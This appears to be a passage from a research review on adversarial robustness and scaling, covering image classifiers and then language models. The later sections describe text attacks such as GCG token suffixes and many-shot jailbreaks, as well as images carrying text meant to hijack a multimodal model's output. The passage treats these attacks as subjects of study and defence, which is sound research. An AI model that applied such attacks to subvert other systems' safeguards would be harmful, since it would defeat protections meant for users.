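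An attacked image counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid, and these made up about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as a dog when the original showed a horse. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

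Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The second increase is partly circular, because the rule removes images that people failed to recognise.

The study had only three participants, all colleagues who knew CIFAR-10 and knew that the images had been attacked. Accuracy might be lower in a larger group without that knowledge, or higher among people with more practice on such small, blurred images. The estimate also assumes perfect human accuracy on 7,371 images that nobody checked.

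People also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so part of the gap between 90.46% and 100% comes from pictures that are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels even without an attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, so 90.46% is not the robust accuracy of human vision. That would have to be measured with perturbations designed to fool people, and it could be lower.

Which images become invalid depends on the network under attack, so a list of invalid images made with one network would not suit another. Changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, while changes that fool a very robust one have to resemble features of another class. The problem therefore grows as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the label. They also found that the weaker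 attack used in training had made an image ambiguous, so some training images may teach the network a label that no longer fits.

Both estimates are 90%, which is suggestive, but each could easily be off by several points. The evidence that a limit below 100% exists at this budget is stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

### Transformers on generated images

Every network in the scaling study was a WideResNet, so its constants may not hold for other designs. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Earlier transformers had done worse than WideResNets on CIFAR-10, which Wu, Song and colleagues attribute to overfitting on too little data.

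ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 were trained on Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images, with a procedure close to theirs. ViT-B/2 has about a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16, and ViT-L/2 has about the same number as WideResNet-70-16.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
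| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling the length of training helped the smaller network more than roughly tripling its size did. The larger network gained 2.8 points from training five times as long. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, that longer run used about 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record run. A transformer of similar size then scored 1.3 points higher than the WideResNet, with fewer distinct images.

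The transformers depended heavily on generated images. A ViT-B/2 trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 73.8% when nine tenths of the training images were generated and 73.6% when all of them were.

The 74.97% would be a new record, but the group measured it themselves and it doesn't appear on RobustBench. They also chose some training settings by comparing test-set accuracies, which can raise the final score slightly. Their claimed 3.9-point improvement is over Peng and colleagues' network, not Bartoldson and colleagues'. The result still shows that a different architecture can shift the curve, so the limit for WideResNets may not apply to all networks.

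### Larger networks and datasets on ImageNet

Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has more images and they are larger. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2019), Xie and Yuille adversarially trained residual networks of up to 638 layers on ImageNet. Robust accuracy kept rising with depth, whereas accuracy in ordinary training hardly improves beyond about 150 layers. They argue that networks considered deep for ordinary training are still shallow for adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues had suspected this in 2016, when training on iterative attacks failed on their network.

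ImageNet remained less studied than CIFAR-10. In 2023 Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, noted that researchers had hardly explored adversarial training on ImageNet with newer architectures. They developed a training scheme that works across several of these architectures, and compared networks of about 20 to 110 million parameters. The best ImageNet network on the public leaderboard in mid-2024 had a robust accuracy of 59.56% at the usual perturbation budget of 4/255. This budget is half the one used for CIFAR-10, but the network has to choose among 1,000 classes instead of 10.

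*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) cites gains from 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10 and from larger networks on ImageNet as signs that scale would help. It describes a way to train adversarially with less compute, which made it possible to use a very large transformer and about a billion web images, and reports an improvement of about 11 points over the previous ImageNet record. Because both the network and the dataset grew by a large factor, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Nobody has fitted a scaling law like Bartoldson and colleagues' to ImageNet at this scale, though they call for a test of whether network and data should also grow together there.

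### Scale without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks pasted geometric masks or other objects onto the images, changed colours, added blur and similar corruptions, or replaced photographs with drawings and other renditions. None of the attacks were gradient-based. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

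The average success rate fell with the number of training images x according to

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(x)

in percentage points. From 1.2 million to 22 billion images, an increase of about 18,000 times, this line falls from 36% to 23%. For model size the slope was 13.4 points for each tenfold increase.

Models trained on more images also tended to be larger (the correlation is 0.59), so the slope for data alone is partly an effect of model size. Data curation also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images were still slightly less robust.

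This trend is compatible with Rakin and colleagues' finding that undefended networks failed under PGD at every size they tested. A mask or a blur doesn't depend on the model, so a model can learn to cope with such changes in general, whereas a gradient attack searches for whatever that particular model handles worst. Zimmerli and colleagues' models had no min-max training, apart from a few that they fine-tuned on images with masks. Their results show that more images and larger models help with visible distortions, but give no estimate of worst-case accuracy within a small perturbation budget.

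### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why robustness is still far from solved. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. If a network perceived images as people do, its manifold for "cat" would contain only pictures that people would call cats.

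They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing the image along the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

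The set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class have about 10. On ImageNet, a standard network's sets have more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and photographs have about 20. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do. Most images sampled from the network's sets look like noise.

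A set with nearly as many dimensions as the space around it is close to every point in that space. Salvatore and colleagues model the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. If each coordinate of an image and of the ellipsoid's centre is uniform between 0 and 1, the difference between corresponding coordinates has variance 1/6. The ellipsoid can't reduce the distance in the D − d directions in which it has no extent, so these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. At D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when d = D. On this view, the images that a network confidently classifies as cats form such a set, so every photograph of a dog lies close to one of them.

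The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets of lower dimension that lie farther from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from RobustBench, and a similar pattern on ImageNet. The participation ratio in the most robust networks was about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the value for photographs. In Peng and colleagues' network, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer. None of these networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its sets.

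The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, since adversarial training could lower the dimension as a side effect. The measurements may also overstate the case, for three reasons.

An attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by a squared distance of only about 3. In the ellipsoid model, the squared distance is about 50 even when the set spans every dimension. The model explains why distance falls with dimension, but not why such small attacks succeed.

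The threshold of 0.9 is also an ordinary level of confidence for a standard network but an extreme one for a robust network. Standard networks often give 95% probability or more to the correct class when they classify a test image correctly, while robust networks usually give only 60% to 70%. An attack doesn't have to make the network confident, because it succeeds as soon as a wrong class has the highest probability.

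The sampling method probably also links the two predictions. A standard network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples stay almost as varied as the noise, which fills all 3,072 dimensions. A robust network needs a much larger change, so its samples have more in common. Dimension and distance may therefore both reflect how far the search has to move an image, which is closely related to robustness.

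Salvatore and colleagues think generated training images bring the network's sets closer to the real distribution of photographs, which would explain why these images help. Their account differs from Bartoldson and colleagues' on human vision. Salvatore and colleagues start by observing that perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. That holds for ordinary networks, but attacks on the most robust network sometimes fool both, as with the 727 invalid images. Low dimension may be necessary for robustness, but at this perturbation budget even a network with human perception would misclassify some attacked images.

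## Model size and adversarial training in language models

Language models might gain robustness from scale as image classifiers have, but an adversary does something quite different to text than to a photograph.

### Attacks on text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed by 3%. A text adversary replaces some tokens or adds new ones and leaves the rest alone, which is more like pasting a sticker onto a photograph than adding faint noise to it.

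Most of the theorems about images need an adversary who can shift every coordinate slightly. In the Gaussian model, such shifts erase the evidence in the input. An adversary who adds ten tokens to the end of an email can't erase any of the original text. A classifier that ignored the last ten tokens would be immune to this attack, so a robust classifier exists and needs hardly any extra capacity or data. The law of robustness limits how smooth a small model can be over a continuous input space. Swapping one token for another is a jump, so smoothness over short distances gives little protection against it.

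The bounds of Montasser and colleagues apply to language models because they allow any set of perturbations. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens. One of the bounds uses the natural logarithm of that number, which is only 108, compared with about 8,700 for CIFAR-10 images. But the bounds assume a learner with no prior training, while a language model has usually been trained on billions of tokens before adversarial training begins. The theory therefore gives no useful estimate of how many attacked examples such a model needs, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

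### Size without adversarial training

Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, tested Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data, so they differ mainly in size. They turned each model into a binary classifier for four tasks: recognising spam emails, judging whether an IMDB film review is positive, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. The classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. A 2025 revision added two harder tasks and a second family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

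The two main attacks each added ten tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random tokens until the model makes a mistake. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to choose better tokens and is much stronger. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of texts the model classified correctly before the attack that it then got wrong. Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy multiplied by one minus this rate. They assumed that the added tokens don't change the correct answer, and checked a random sample by hand for tasks whose design didn't guarantee this.

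Without adversarial training, larger models were somewhat harder to attack, but the trend was weak and the attack success rate didn't fall steadily with size. Starting from a different checkpoint late in pretraining, or from different random weights in the classification layer, changed robustness at least as much as a tenfold increase in size did. A small model with adversarial training was more robust than a large one without it.

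Results on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are also mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists several earlier studies. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but models without this training did not. Another found no relation between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a third, which filled the prompt with many examples of bad behaviour, the attack needed fewer examples to succeed on larger models.

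Size does raise the attacker's bill, because every step of an attack has to run the model. Howe and colleagues therefore express attack compute κ as a fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, and the cost of processing a token is proportional to the number of parameters, so a given number of attack steps costs the same fraction at every size. They then fit the success rate ρ with

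ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ·κᵃ

If a is 0.5, for example, an attacker needs four times the compute to double the odds of success. Under GCG, the value of a generally fell with model size on the spam and film review tasks, so extra compute helped the attacker less against larger models. On the password and word-length tasks, size made almost no difference. Larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

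### Training examples and compute

GCG is far too slow to attack every training text at every step, the way PGD training attacks images. In the revised experiments, each round of adversarial training attacked 200 more texts and added the attacked versions to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 texts, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size, while accuracy on clean texts stayed the same or improved.

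Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given robustness, but they used more compute. In the 2024 version's experiments, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four, and used slightly less compute. That version also reported that larger models end up more robust. The revised version is more cautious and reports that large models keep any initial advantage but don't increase it.

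The two versions give different results on whether training on random tokens protects against GCG. In the 2024 version, models with more than 100 million parameters seemed to benefit most. GCG succeeded against them less than 25% of the time after four rounds of this training, but about 70% of the time against smaller models after ten rounds. In the revised version, the small models gained more, though GCG still succeeded on well over half of the texts, and the large models gained little. The 2024 tests ran GCG for only 10 steps and the later ones for up to 128, which may explain the reversal.

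Robustness also depends on where the attack adds its tokens. Models trained against tokens at the end of the text were also tested against GCG with tokens inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size was reliably robust. Adversarial training had evidently not taught the models to ignore irrelevant tokens in every position.

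Howe and colleagues also found that, for a model of fixed size, doubling the compute spent on adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. If both sides keep doubling their compute, attacks will therefore succeed more often. But adversarial training was more effective on larger models, and if that trend continues, defenders could eventually gain the advantage by increasing model size too. These results compare growth rates, not absolute amounts of compute. The defender spends compute on adversarial training once for the whole model, while the attacker spends it again for each text.

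### Defence compute as a share of pretraining

In October 2026 Canale used the public data from these Pythia runs to estimate how fast the compute needed for defence grows with model size, and trained no new classifiers for this part of the study. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the protocol, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the result before looking at any outcome.

The cost B of a defence is all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until GCG succeeds on at most 10% of texts. The success rate has to stay at or below 10% at the next test, and clean accuracy has to stay within two points of its starting value. Canale fits

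B = a·N^α

Pretraining compute is proportional to N in this family, so if the exponent α is below 1, the compute needed for the defence shrinks relative to pretraining compute as N grows. The main analysis covers spam detection, with two training runs for each of eight models ranging from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The test attack was GCG with 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack in training. Robustness was measured only every few rounds, so the compute needed for the defence is known only to within an interval, which the fit takes into account.

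All 16 runs met the target. The compute needed to defend a model grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so the largest model, about 340 times the size of the smallest, took about 33 times as much compute to defend. As a share of pretraining compute, the compute for defense fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, which agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models learn from fewer examples.

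| Task | Model sizes | Exponent α | 95% interval | Interval allowing for eight analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Film reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| Word length | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

Under the registered rule, scale helps if the entire last interval lies below 0.9. The word-length task narrowly misses this criterion, so its result counts as undetermined. On the spam task, changing the target to 5% or 20%, or using a weaker test attack, gave exponents between 0.47 and 0.58.

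The exponents apply only to models trained on GCG. When models trained on random tokens instead, GCG's success rate never fell to the 10% target at any model size on any of the four tasks. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so no exponent could be fitted. Image classifiers trained on FGSM had similarly failed against PGD.

Changes in the training procedure may account for part of the favourable result. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest, at 11.6 billion parameters, only 5, so that every model used similar compute. The training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's full set of rounds, so small models spent many rounds on weak attacks. Canale acknowledges that this probably inflates the compute for small models and lowers the exponent. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but their exponent is 0.25 with an interval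 from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

The exponent may also rise with model size. Suppose the resources needed for defence have one part that grows as N^0.5 and another that grows as N^1.2, and the second is 1% of the total for the smallest model. Over a thousandfold increase in size, the average exponent is about 0.62, but at the top of the range it is 0.89. Canale proves that a power law fitted to any such sum underestimates the resources needed for larger models. The spam data curve slightly in this direction, but the curvature isn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). The result is therefore reasonable evidence that defence came to need relatively fewer resources up to 2.6 billion parameters, for simple classifiers and one family of attacks, and weak evidence about much larger models. Canale says it isn't evidence about assistants or other risks.

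### Smooth trends after adversarial training

Search engines also show noisy robustness before adversarial training and regular improvement afterwards. A dense retrieval model turns each query and document into a list of numbers and ranks documents by how well their numbers match the query's. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained such models with 0.5 to about 82 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 examples. Their adversary replaced important words in a document with synonyms to move it up the ranking. This resembles an attack on images more than adding tokens does, because it roughly preserves the meaning and spreads the change through the text.

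In models with standard training, robustness generally improved with size and data but fluctuated too much to fit a curve. After adversarial training, the loss under attack followed

L = (M/N)^μ + δ

with M = 694,000, μ = 1.14 and δ = 0.22. A similar formula fitted the number of training examples, with M = 2,810, μ = 0.80 and δ = 0.07. The fit was closer for data (R² = 0.995) than for model size (0.908).

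The constants are less convincing than the shape of the curves. For the largest model trained on nearly all the data, the formula for size gives a loss of about 0.22, while the formula for data gives about 0.09. The size formula also implies that models above about 10 million parameters have almost nothing left to gain from size, which is hard to trust if the loss floor is uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest that models behave erratically because standard training includes nothing like the attacked documents. That would also explain why differences between Pythia checkpoints mattered so much before adversarial training.

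### Computation at inference

A model can also use more computation when it answers. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps first, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this as a defence in 2025. According to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), Zaremba's team told a model to ignore a marked part of its input that contained the attacker's text, and found that the success rate of several text attacks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate of images made to fool other models fell only from 46% to 39% and then stopped falling.

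Longer reasoning leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike adding parameters or training data, but it uses extra compute on every query. The largest model in Canale's analysis needed 0.03% of pretraining compute for its defence. The same compute would cover 2,048 additional tokens of reasoning on about 130,000 queries. A busy service would quickly pass that number, so if both methods work equally well, training takes less compute to reach a given amount of robustness.

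McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning doesn't replace adversarial training, because a model can only reason its way past an attack if it can still follow instructions while under attack. They expect this to depend on how closely the model's training data resemble the attacked input. They tested three models that take images and text, each with a different amount of adversarial training. Each model had to describe a picture containing text meant to hijack the answer, while a gradient attack with a budget of 16/255 pushed it to produce the attacker's sentence. In some runs, the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the picture. A higher attacker's loss means a less successful attack.

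| Adversarial training | Average score under attack on standard tasks | Attacker's loss without the instruction | Attacker's loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Image encoder only | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. The experiment was small, with two runs per setting, and its three models differ in more than their robustness. It also tested the effect of an instruction rather than of longer reasoning. A second comparison is more direct because it changes a single model. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, gained little robustness from longer reasoning. After McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned only the part that processes images, longer reasoning helped significantly.
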